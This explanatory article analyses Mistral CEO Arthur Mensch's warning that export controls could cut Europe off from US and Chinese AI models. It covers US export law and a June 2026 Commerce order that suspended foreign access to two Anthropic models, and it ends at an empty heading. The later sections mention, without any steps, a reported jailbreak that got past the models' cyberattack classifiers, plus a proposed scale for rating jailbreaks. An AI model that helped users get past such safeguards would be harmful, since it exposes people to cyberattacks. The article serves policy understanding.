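# Arthur Mensch's warning that export controls could cut Europe off from American and Chinese AI models

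## What did Arthur Mensch say in Berlin?

On 2 November 2026, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, warned in Berlin that European companies could soon lose access to the most capable American and Chinese AI models. He argued that AI increasingly counts as a weapon of war and so falls under export controls, which are laws requiring government permission to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. As a result, he said, the next generation of American or Chinese models might never reach Europe. He proposed that Europe build its own models.

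Mensch spoke at the Digitalgipfel, the German government's annual technology summit. A preview by the news agency dpa, *Regierung lädt zu Digitalgipfel*, put attendance at more than 1,000 people from politics, business and science. Almost the whole programme was about AI. On the day Mensch spoke, the government's AI task force published a report in which it gave Germany at most 18 months to make the main decisions or fall behind (Leisegang, *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, 2026).

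Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. The company trains large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, and sells them to businesses and governments. *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet*, an agency story Euractiv published in September, says Mistral is regarded as Europe's leading developer of AI models. Mensch had already published an essay on Europe and frontier AI in October, so the Berlin remarks were part of a campaign. Mistral is among the companies most likely to benefit if European governments and businesses act on his warning.

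### What it would mean for a model not to arrive

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The German coverage uses *Spitzenmodelle* ("top models") to mean much the same thing. A trained model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model.

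Some developers publish a model's weights for download, under a licence they write themselves, which makes it an open-weight model. A manufacturer in Stuttgart can copy the files to its own servers and keep running them even if the developer goes bankrupt or its government changes the law. Mistral has released many of its models this way. Other developers keep the weights to themselves, and their models are called closed. Customers get only API access, which means their software sends a request over the network to the developer's or a cloud company's data centre and receives an answer. The provider can end this access at any time. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT work mostly like this.

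An export restriction could cut off a firm that relies on API access overnight, because the firm holds no copy of the model. A firm running an open-weight model would keep what it has and lose only later versions, a loss that matters more the faster models improve. Mensch's warning, as reported, concerned the next generation of models, which both kinds of customer could lose.

### The argument as dpa reported it

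What the public knows of the speech comes from one dpa report. Löw (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, carries the fullest version, on the German trade site it-daily.net. It gives Mensch's argument in roughly these steps:

1. AI increasingly counts as a weapon of war. (Paraphrase.)
2. "That means that they fall under export controls." (Quotation; "they" is presumably the models.)
3. As a result, export restrictions could keep the next generation of American or Chinese models out of Europe. (Paraphrase.)
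4. It would be a dangerous mistake to leave the development of large language models to the United States and China. Anyone who does not own the technology comes to depend on foreign suppliers, whose power keeps growing. (Paraphrase.)
5. Europe must therefore be able to produce reasoning models of its own. It is "absolutely critical" that it has its own factory for models that reason and for world models. (The two words in quotation marks are a quotation, the rest paraphrase.)

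A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before answering, which helps most in mathematics, programming and planning. A world model learns to predict how a physical environment behaves. A robot could use one to anticipate what will happen when it pushes a box.

Mensch's case contains two arguments. Steps 1 to 3 are about Washington or Beijing forbidding the sale. Step 4 is about suppliers, and it would hold to some degree even if no government ever restricted anything, because a company that depends on one foreign provider is exposed to that provider's prices and terms. Someone who thinks export controls on models for Europe are far-fetched could still accept step 4. But they would probably want a smaller and slower programme than someone who expects a cut-off within a model generation, because the urgency in Mensch's case comes from the first three steps.

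Step 5 also requires that Europe be able to build what it would be missing, which the earlier steps do not establish. On this point Mensch said, again in paraphrase, that AI is more than a software problem and is a massive industrial undertaking comparable to building up civil nuclear power. He said Europe has excellent people and a strong industrial base, but has to mobilise more capital to build the necessary compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models.

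Mensch's nuclear comparison may hint at who should pay, since his native France built most of its reactors through a state-owned utility, in about fifteen years from the mid-1970s. However, dpa's paraphrase includes no such suggestion. Governments also buy and sell civil nuclear technology across borders, under strict controls because it has military uses. That precedent suggests that allies can still have access to a technology that is under export controls.

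### How much of this is in Mensch's own words

Löw quotes only nine German words from Mensch, apart from the technical term "reasoning": seven in the sentence about export controls and two in "absolutely critical". Even these may be dpa's translation, since Mensch may well have spoken English. Löw does not put "weapon of war" (*Kriegswaffe*), the phrase that made the headlines, in quotation marks.

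Journalists writing in German use the subjunctive verb form for reported speech and the ordinary form for what they assert themselves. dpa uses the subjunctive for the statement that AI increasingly counts as a weapon of war, so it is attributing that statement to Mensch. It does the same with the sentences about dependence, talent and capital.

In one paragraph, dpa gives its own background. It attributes the supposed classification to advanced AI's dual-use potential, meaning that the technology could have both civilian and military uses. The military uses it lists are battlefield awareness, automated cyberattacks and the control of autonomous weapons. It adds that Washington has already restricted or banned exports of high-performance AI chips and modern chipmaking technology to China to protect the US lead.

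This background supports Mensch less than it seems to. A dual-use product has a civilian market by definition, and a government that controls its export is not declaring it a weapon. The chip rules cover hardware and target China. They are relevant because they show that the United States will use export law to stay ahead in AI, but a European bank that wants API access to an American model is in a different position from a Chinese firm that wants to buy chips. The paragraph omits a closer precedent, the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic.

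The story's headline, summary and caption also differ from its body. The headline in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (2026) is a question, "AI as a weapon of war?", followed by the statement that Europe faces export controls. According to the summary, Europe's firms could soon be cut off if AI counts as a weapon of war. According to the picture caption, large language models could come to count as weapons of war in the future. Only in the body does Mensch describe something already under way. *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (2026), from dpa's financial wire, has the same questioning headline and the same opening sentence about Mensch, so the mismatch does not come from one newspaper's editing.

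It matters which version is right. The conditional version is hard to dispute and commits Mensch to little, because governments that treated frontier models as weapons would presumably restrict them. The claim about a trend can be checked, since it is true only if some authority is classifying models as weapons under some law and the practice is spreading. But dpa doesn't say who is doing the classifying, and its report names no statute or control list. Perhaps Mensch named one on stage and the agency cut it. A listener might also have taken "weapon of war" as a loose way of saying that defence ministries now care about AI, which is true but has no legal consequence in itself.

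There seems to be no public recording of the session and no second account by someone who attended. The outlets that ran the story used dpa's text. Chancellor Friedrich Merz's speech at the same summit is on the federal government's website, so his wording is easy to check. It is safest to treat only the nine quoted words as Mensch's own and the rest as a competent reporter's summary, probably right in substance but uncertain in emphasis.

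### The other executives

According to the same dpa report, Tanja Rückert, head of digital at the engineering company Bosch, said that Europe should build on its strengths in industrial applications. She saw the opportunity in world models trained on real data from factories and vehicles. Such data are not on the internet, so the companies that own the machines have an advantage, which she considered decisive for safe and reliable industrial AI. Robin Rombach, co-founder and chief executive of the German start-up Black Forest Labs, stressed visual world models that learn intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects fall, slide and collide. He called them crucial for robotics.

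All three wanted Europe to build world models, but they differed on language models. Mensch wanted Europe to make reasoning models too, and to compete directly with the American and Chinese developers. Rückert's advice suggests that Europe should specialise where it holds data that nobody else has. That could be the better business plan, but it only partly addresses the danger Mensch described. If American models became unavailable, a world model trained in a Bosch factory would not write a bank's software or read an insurer's contracts.

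The three executives also each recommended roughly what their own company offers. Bosch has factories, Black Forest Labs makes visual models and Mistral makes language models. Their agreement that Europe should invest in AI is therefore weak evidence that it should, although such recommendations are normal at an industry summit and people tend to know most about their own field.

### Merz and the meaning of sovereignty

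Merz shared the worry about dependence, though the coverage does not report him predicting a cut-off. *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him, via Reuters, as calling digital sovereignty "a truly existential question". He said Germany must "at all costs, avoid becoming entirely dependent on third parties", because a country without control of AI would increasingly depend on the countries that have it. He wanted Germany to develop and operate its own technology along the whole supply chain, from hardware to software, and admitted that this would take an enormous effort. He named Canada and France as partners. The government's aims include quadrupling German AI computing power by 2030.

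Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), a digital rights group's response to the speech, describes a double strategy in which Germany develops its own models while its companies use foreign ones to stay competitive until the German ones are ready. The group objects that German governments have done the same for decades while dependence on American firms kept growing. Leisegang also describes the American models as a bridge, and sees a retreat from the previous year, when Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, campaigned for more independence from the United States and China.

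Mensch's warning, if it is right, does the most damage to Germany's double strategy of using American models while it builds its own. That strategy is sensible only if the American models stay available until the German ones are ready. If Washington could cut off access at short notice, Germany would have to finish its own models sooner, or keep a substitute in reserve that it could run without anyone's consent. If Washington is very unlikely to do so, the strategy looks reasonable, and the remaining complaint is about whether the government is really building German models.

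Critics also complained about the lack of civil society groups at the summit. Leisegang found them largely absent and apparently unwanted, and Menhard (2026) reported in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* that the organisers had either not invited them or moved them to side events.

Menhard also notes that the summit's motto promised "sovereign" AI, but neither the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, nor anyone else from the government explained what that meant. It could mean models developed in Europe, or open models from anywhere. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, a trade association, told Menhard that only open-source models and applications give users full control. In Menhard's account, the main visible result of Germany's technology alliance with Canada is that Cohere, a Canadian company that makes closed models, bought the German start-up Aleph Alpha. Whether the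 purchase made Germany more sovereign depends on how the word is defined.

A workable definition of AI sovereignty is the ability of a state or region to obtain, run, inspect and change the AI it relies on without another state's permission. *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (Zensus, 2026) presents an easier standard for digital sovereignty in general, from the German digital industry association Bitkom. Under Bitkom's definition, a sovereign country has substantial abilities of its own in key digital technologies, decides freely which foreign countries it buys from, and does not depend one-sidedly on particular foreign sources. Germany could therefore import most of its AI and still count as sovereign, as long as it had real capabilities at home and a choice of suppliers abroad. Mensch's scenario is a problem for this definition because Germany would lose its American and Chinese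 supply at the same time, and so lose that choice.

Under the stricter definition, a country can be sovereign in some respects and dependent in others. Someone with a Chinese open-weight model on a server in Frankfurt can run, inspect and change it, but Beijing could stop them from obtaining the next version. A closed model from a French company would be safe from an American or Chinese export ban on the model itself, but its German customers could not inspect the weights or keep using the model if the provider withdrew it. An open-weight model made in Europe would do well on all four criteria, but it would also have to be good enough for people to want to use it.

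## How can export control law apply to an AI model?

A government can restrict exports of an AI model without classing it as a weapon, so Mensch could be right about the controls even if governments never accept his premise that AI increasingly counts as a weapon of war. They already control exports of machine tools, lasers and computer chips that are not classed as weapons, and the United States used the same civilian branch of law when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. Whether a model can be exported depends on the supplying country's law, because German or EU law cannot oblige the United States to allow it.

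### Weapons, munitions and dual-use goods

*Kriegswaffe*, the word in the German headlines, is a legal term. Germany's constitution forbids anyone to make, transport or sell weapons designed for warfare without the federal government's permission, and an annex to the War Weapons Control Act of 1961 lists these weapons. The list includes missiles, combat aircraft, warships, tanks and machine guns, but not AI models. The act also wouldn't govern the American cutoff Mensch warns about, because the US government would withhold an American model under American law.

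A munitions list also covers software and technical information made for military use. The US State Department keeps one under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It could cover a targeting system built around an AI model. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, it could also cover some of the text that an ordinary chatbot produces, because ITAR defines technical data by its function. But the list does not name general-purpose models.

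The two relevant dual-use lists are in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department administers, and EU Regulation 2021/821. The EU regulation controls exports from the Union, so it could restrict Mistral's sales abroad but does nothing to secure imports. According to *Curbing Code*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, the European Commission was finalising a risk assessment to decide whether AI needed export controls. The Commission's September 2025 update to the EU list added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, but not general-purpose models.

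American and European officials can also require a licence for an unlisted product if they believe it is headed for certain forbidden uses, such as a weapons programme in an embargoed country. A model can therefore be controlled even if no list mentions it. As of December 2026, none of the lists described here appears to have an entry for general-purpose AI models. The American dual-use list formally had one until 19 November.

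Until 1996 the US government classed most strong encryption software as a munition. American companies such as Netscape therefore gave foreign customers, including those in allied countries, a browser with much shorter encryption keys, which were far easier to break. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the dual-use list. By 2000 the Commerce Department had dropped most of the restrictions, under pressure from industry and from programmers who argued in court that source code was protected speech. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* concludes from those disputes that the government can control code even though it is intangible.

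US controls on encryption are the best historical support for Mensch's warning, because Washington classed a civilian product as a munition and Europeans got a worse version. But the policy collapsed within a decade, partly because foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves from published mathematics. Far fewer organisations can train a frontier model, so the pressure to drop the controls might be weaker this time.

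### How the American system works

Congress laid the foundation in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). As Congress's audit office explains in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the act authorises the President to regulate exports of technologies and other items, mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the detailed rules, which are the EAR. In an ordinary case an exporter has to work out four things:

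1. Whether the rules cover the product at all. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Software that its maker has published for anyone to take is generally outside them.
2. Whether the product is on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, called an Export Control Classification Number, and gives the reasons for control.
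3. What is happening to the product. An export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the user or the use within one foreign country.
4. Where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The list entry and the destination together usually settle whether the exporter needs a licence.

A licence requirement is not a ban, since Commerce can say yes. But until it does, the effect on the customer is the same.

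Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. If an engineer in Detroit shows it to a German colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Germany, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents, so it would not cover the same colleague with a green card. Deemed exports matter a great deal to AI companies because these companies employ many foreigners. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that a control on model weights alone could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic would need to fix the fault that worried the government.

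Commerce can also bypass the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for particular transactions. The requirement applies at once, without a published draft or public comment period. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment that sell to China. The letters also move through the government more quickly. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that letters do not necessarily go through the same process. He added that AI companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

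The June directive was a letter of this kind. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the directive's two legal grounds. One is a section of ECRA that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a section of the EAR that lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

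Neither ground requires the model to be classed as a weapon or put on a list. This answers the question dpa's report left open about which law could support Mensch's argument. However, the second ground fits Europe badly because the provision concerns a handful of hostile countries. Commerce used it to demand a licence for every foreign person, including Germans, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

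### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government has tried once to control models through a public list. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was meant to spread American AI abroad on American terms. The White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls it essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails".

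Most of the rule was about chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, number 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, the individual additions and multiplications that computers perform while adjusting the weights. Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even above the threshold. The reason was presumably that restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one.

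The control also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology, according to King & Spalding, another law firm. A closed model above the threshold, trained in France by a French company on Nvidia chips, would have been subject to American export law. This complicates Mensch's remedy, because building a model in Europe does not automatically put it outside that law.

An exception would have let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries send closed weights abroad without an individual licence, except to arms-embargoed countries. The list of eighteen allies included ten EU member states, among them Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. Companies headquartered in the other seventeen, such as Poland, Austria and Portugal, could not use the exception for weights, and the rule capped the number of advanced chips those countries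 could import. The only public US regime for model weights therefore treated Poland less favourably than Germany, although both are NATO members.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The Bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had never completed the steps needed to repeal it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

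The regulations still had an entry for model weights on the day of the June directive, but Commerce did not rely on it. A control on weights would not have affected Anthropic's customers, who never receive the weights.

A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the removal. The rule adds controls on chips instead. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exclusion for American-owned companies there. They also need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau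 or other arms-embargoed countries. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

A data centre in Frankfurt with a big Chinese-owned customer could therefore need a licence. But the new controls do not restrict a German company's use of an American model.

Commerce may yet return to controlling models through a list. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category where the Bureau can place items while it works out permanent controls. The Bureau did this in 2020 with a narrow class of software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. European customers might prefer a list because companies can plan around its published thresholds and exceptions, whereas a letter can arrive without warning and cover any model Commerce chooses.

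### Is using a model over the internet an export?

A developer that sends model weights from California to Frankfurt is fairly clearly exporting them. An API customer receives only the model's answers, and the weights stay where they are.

For years the Bureau held that this kind of use is not an export, and it said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises the position: a company could host software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A closed model offered through an API closely fits that description.

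*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, adds an argument about deemed exports, which require a "release" of technology or source code. The Bureau explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A user of Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

The government's most promising reply relies on distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to an enormous number of questions. If customers can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access looks more like a transfer. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. With enough work, an engineer can reconstruct source code from object code, yet the definition of a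 deemed export expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a controlled release.

The comparison works well for a German engineer in Detroit but less well for one in Munich, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, which take place inside the United States. Sending object code to Germany is an ordinary export, and the rules cover it. For customers in Europe, the better defence is the Bureau's long-standing view that remote use sends them no software.

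Commerce could also try to control the model's answers, which do cross the border. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that an answer might count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, not a summary of a supplier contract. To ban all foreign use, Commerce would also have to claim that the model's safeguards are too weak to block the dangerous answers. Commerce did not write the June directive this way; it named the two models without identifying any controlled item that their answers might help someone build.

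Sanctions law is another possible route. The Treasury Department already uses its emergency economic powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the legal basis for restricting AI models this way is even weaker, partly because Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which might include a model and its output.

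Congress has been working to close the gap. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would add remote access to the activities that the Bureau can license and punish. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported on 30 July that the Senate had not yet voted and that the bill might pass as part of the annual defence act.

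Freshfields describes the bill's definition of remote access as a foreign person using a network to reach an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. Model weights on a server in Virginia would seem to fit. But the sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies renting American chips, and the think tank IAPS, in its publication *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, criticised the Senate text for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. Whether the final law would cover a chatbot probably depends on which version passes.

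Opponents of the June directive cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks power over remote access, since Congress would not need to grant a power that Commerce already had. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle whether it exists. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), the Senate sponsors said only that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access.

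In its November chip rule, the Bureau avoided declaring remote use an export by attaching the licence requirement to the physical chips, based on what the exporter knows about their later use. Wiley concludes that this narrows the old position on cloud services without overturning it. The same method would not work for an American model running on American servers, because nothing has to be shipped.

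All this gives a developer good grounds to sue, but a company that ignores a letter risks criminal and civil penalties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened both in June, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg story. Most companies would comply first and challenge the order afterwards, so even an unlawful order could cut off European users until the dispute is resolved.

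### What an order would do to a German carmaker

Suppose a German carmaker's engineers write software with a closed American model, which they use through an API on servers in the United States. Commerce can cut off their access by writing to the developer, without contacting the carmaker or any German authority. The carmaker could lose the model within an afternoon. In June, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

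The carmaker might also lose more than it expected. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that such an order can reach a model built into other products, such as coding environments, sales platforms and automated agents that pass requests on without the user noticing. If the carmaker has a plant in South Carolina, the German staff there on work visas are foreign nationals too. However, an order against one model leaves the rest running. If the carmaker's software can switch to an older model, it may work less well but keep running.

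The carmaker could instead pay for the same model to run in a Frankfurt data centre, perhaps to keep its designs inside the EU. The weights would already be outside the United States, and neither the questions nor the answers would cross the Atlantic. US export controls could still apply, because American products generally stay under US export rules after they go abroad, and the wording of the June directive covered re-exports and in-country transfers as well as exports. But it is doubtful whether answering a customer in Munich "transfers" a model in Frankfurt, just as it is doubtful whether an API call exports it.

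Who controls the machines matters more. If an American developer or cloud company runs them, it can switch the model off in Frankfurt about as quickly as in Virginia, and it has the same reasons to obey an order to do so. If a German operator holds the weights under a contract, an order could take longer to have an effect. The developer would have to stop sending updates and perhaps withdraw the licence, and the operator would have to decide whether to risk its own business in the United States by carrying on. That might take weeks, though there seems to be no precedent. Developers of closed models have an obvious reason not to hand over their weights, so few customers are likely to have this option.

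Finally, suppose the carmaker has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. No order can stop this in practice. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, observes that developers cannot recall such models after release (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* makes the same point about export law (Khawam, 2026). The American rules also probably don't apply to the copy, because they exempt published software.

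Commerce could block the release of an American model's next version by writing to the developer before it publishes the weights and requiring a licence. Such an order would raise the free-speech question from the encryption cases, which is still open for AI. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all. If the developer is Chinese, the decision about the next version belongs to Beijing. In either case, the order would have no immediate effect on the carmaker's engineers, who could keep using the version they had already downloaded.

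## What happened when the United States blocked foreign access to two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers that night. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, and Europeans can now use its successor, Fable 5.2, on the same published terms as Americans. Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards, is open only to users Anthropic has vetted. Europeans can apply, but it is unclear how many have access.

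The June directive is the main evidence for Mensch's warning, because it came close to what he fears by blocking foreign access to two models for eighteen days. But both models were from one company, Americans lost access too, and the order wasn't aimed at Europe.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later account of the episode, the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that could help with a cyberattack. Anthropic put strong classifiers on Fable 5 and sold it to the public. At launch, the company rated Fable 5 above every model it had previously made generally available.

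Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April with an earlier version, Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to let the organisations responsible for critical software find and fix its flaws before similar models became widespread.

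Europe already had poor access to Mythos before the US government ordered anything. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported on 12 May that Anthropic had limited the preview to government agencies and a group of mostly American firms, such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*, citing the Financial Times, lists eight European countries among them: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland. This was still a small group compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic estimated, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, would probably need such tools.

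Some European organisations were therefore in the programme when the order came. It isn't clear how many had received Mythos 5 itself, which was three days old.

### The night of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, or 11:21 p.m. in Berlin, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order took effect immediately, when most European offices had already closed for the weekend.

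The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it blocked Americans too. Customers could still use its other models, including the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8.

Commerce gave foreign customers no warning and made no exception for allies, although the Diffusion Rule had given companies from ten EU countries special treatment. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff presumably still counted as foreign nationals under the order.

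Customers couldn't rely on Anthropic to resist the order either. The company said publicly that the order was mistaken, but obeyed it the same evening, even though it had the money for a court fight and a strong commercial interest in keeping its best product on sale. A recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion, and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

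The blanket shutdown may have helped Europeans in one way, because American customers wanted the models back too. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans could have kept both models while everyone else lost them, which would have been much closer to the situation Mensch describes. Companies may be better prepared to sort users next time. After the order, Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality.

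### Commerce's reason and Anthropic's objections

The government acted after learning of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department gave no specific details of its concern in the letter, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence when it published its statement that evening. The company called the order a misunderstanding.

Anthropic argued that the reported method was narrow and that other publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the abilities it exposed. Outside testers, the US government and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a range of blocked abilities. The company doubted that any developer could make a model completely jailbreak-proof. It said that if the government recalled every model with a flaw of this size, developers would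 essentially have to stop releasing frontier models.

Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts. In its view, the June directive met none of these conditions. The statement described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably counts people who could have used the model rather than people who had, since it had been out for only three days.

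The company made a stronger claim on 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and with Amazon, whose researchers had found the method. It said that many weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match the most serious result. If this is right, the order kept Europeans from using an American model because of abilities they could get from a Chinese one.

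These are Anthropic's own tests, and it had an obvious interest in playing down the fault. It reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing body, agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but this too is Anthropic's account. Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, told the press in late June that the department had "worked diligently to ensure America remains the global leader in AI" while protecting security, according to Fortune (2026). In the remarks Fortune quotes, he does not address the technical argument.

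It's hard to judge from outside who was right. But the uncertainty matters to European customers whichever side had the better case, because they could not have predicted the order from any published standard. Anthropic itself complained that governments have no agreed test for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak on four things:

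- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the June case would score very low on the scale's first criterion. A scale like this could help a company in Munich guess which faults might make it lose access to a model. But the scale is voluntary, and the Commerce Department could still act even when the score is low.

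### Was the order about Anthropic?

The administration and Anthropic were already in a bitter dispute. In February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused Pentagon contract terms that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Some of the people Kahn quotes therefore saw the June directive as another punishment. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

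Ball also found it inconsistent that the administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China yet wanted to keep the best American models from the British. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, likewise called the order a reversal.

How a European company can protect itself depends on which of Ball's explanations is right. If the quarrel explains the order, the company can protect itself fairly cheaply by also signing a contract with OpenAI or Google. If Washington was worried about what the models can do, it could restrict every American frontier model for the same reason, and a second American supplier would help little.

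The second explanation has some support. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, so personal hostility can't be the only cause. But Anthropic's bad relations with the administration may explain why it got an order rather than a request.

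Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's publicity. The company had presented Mythos as too dangerous for general release and had promoted Fable 5 by describing the safeguards that contained it. "If you describe your product as a munition in every press release", Girnus wrote, a government will eventually believe you. His argument is close to Mensch's claim that AI increasingly counts as a weapon of war, but in Girnus's account Anthropic itself made the comparison with weapons, and Commerce acted on it using ordinary dual-use law.

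### How access came back

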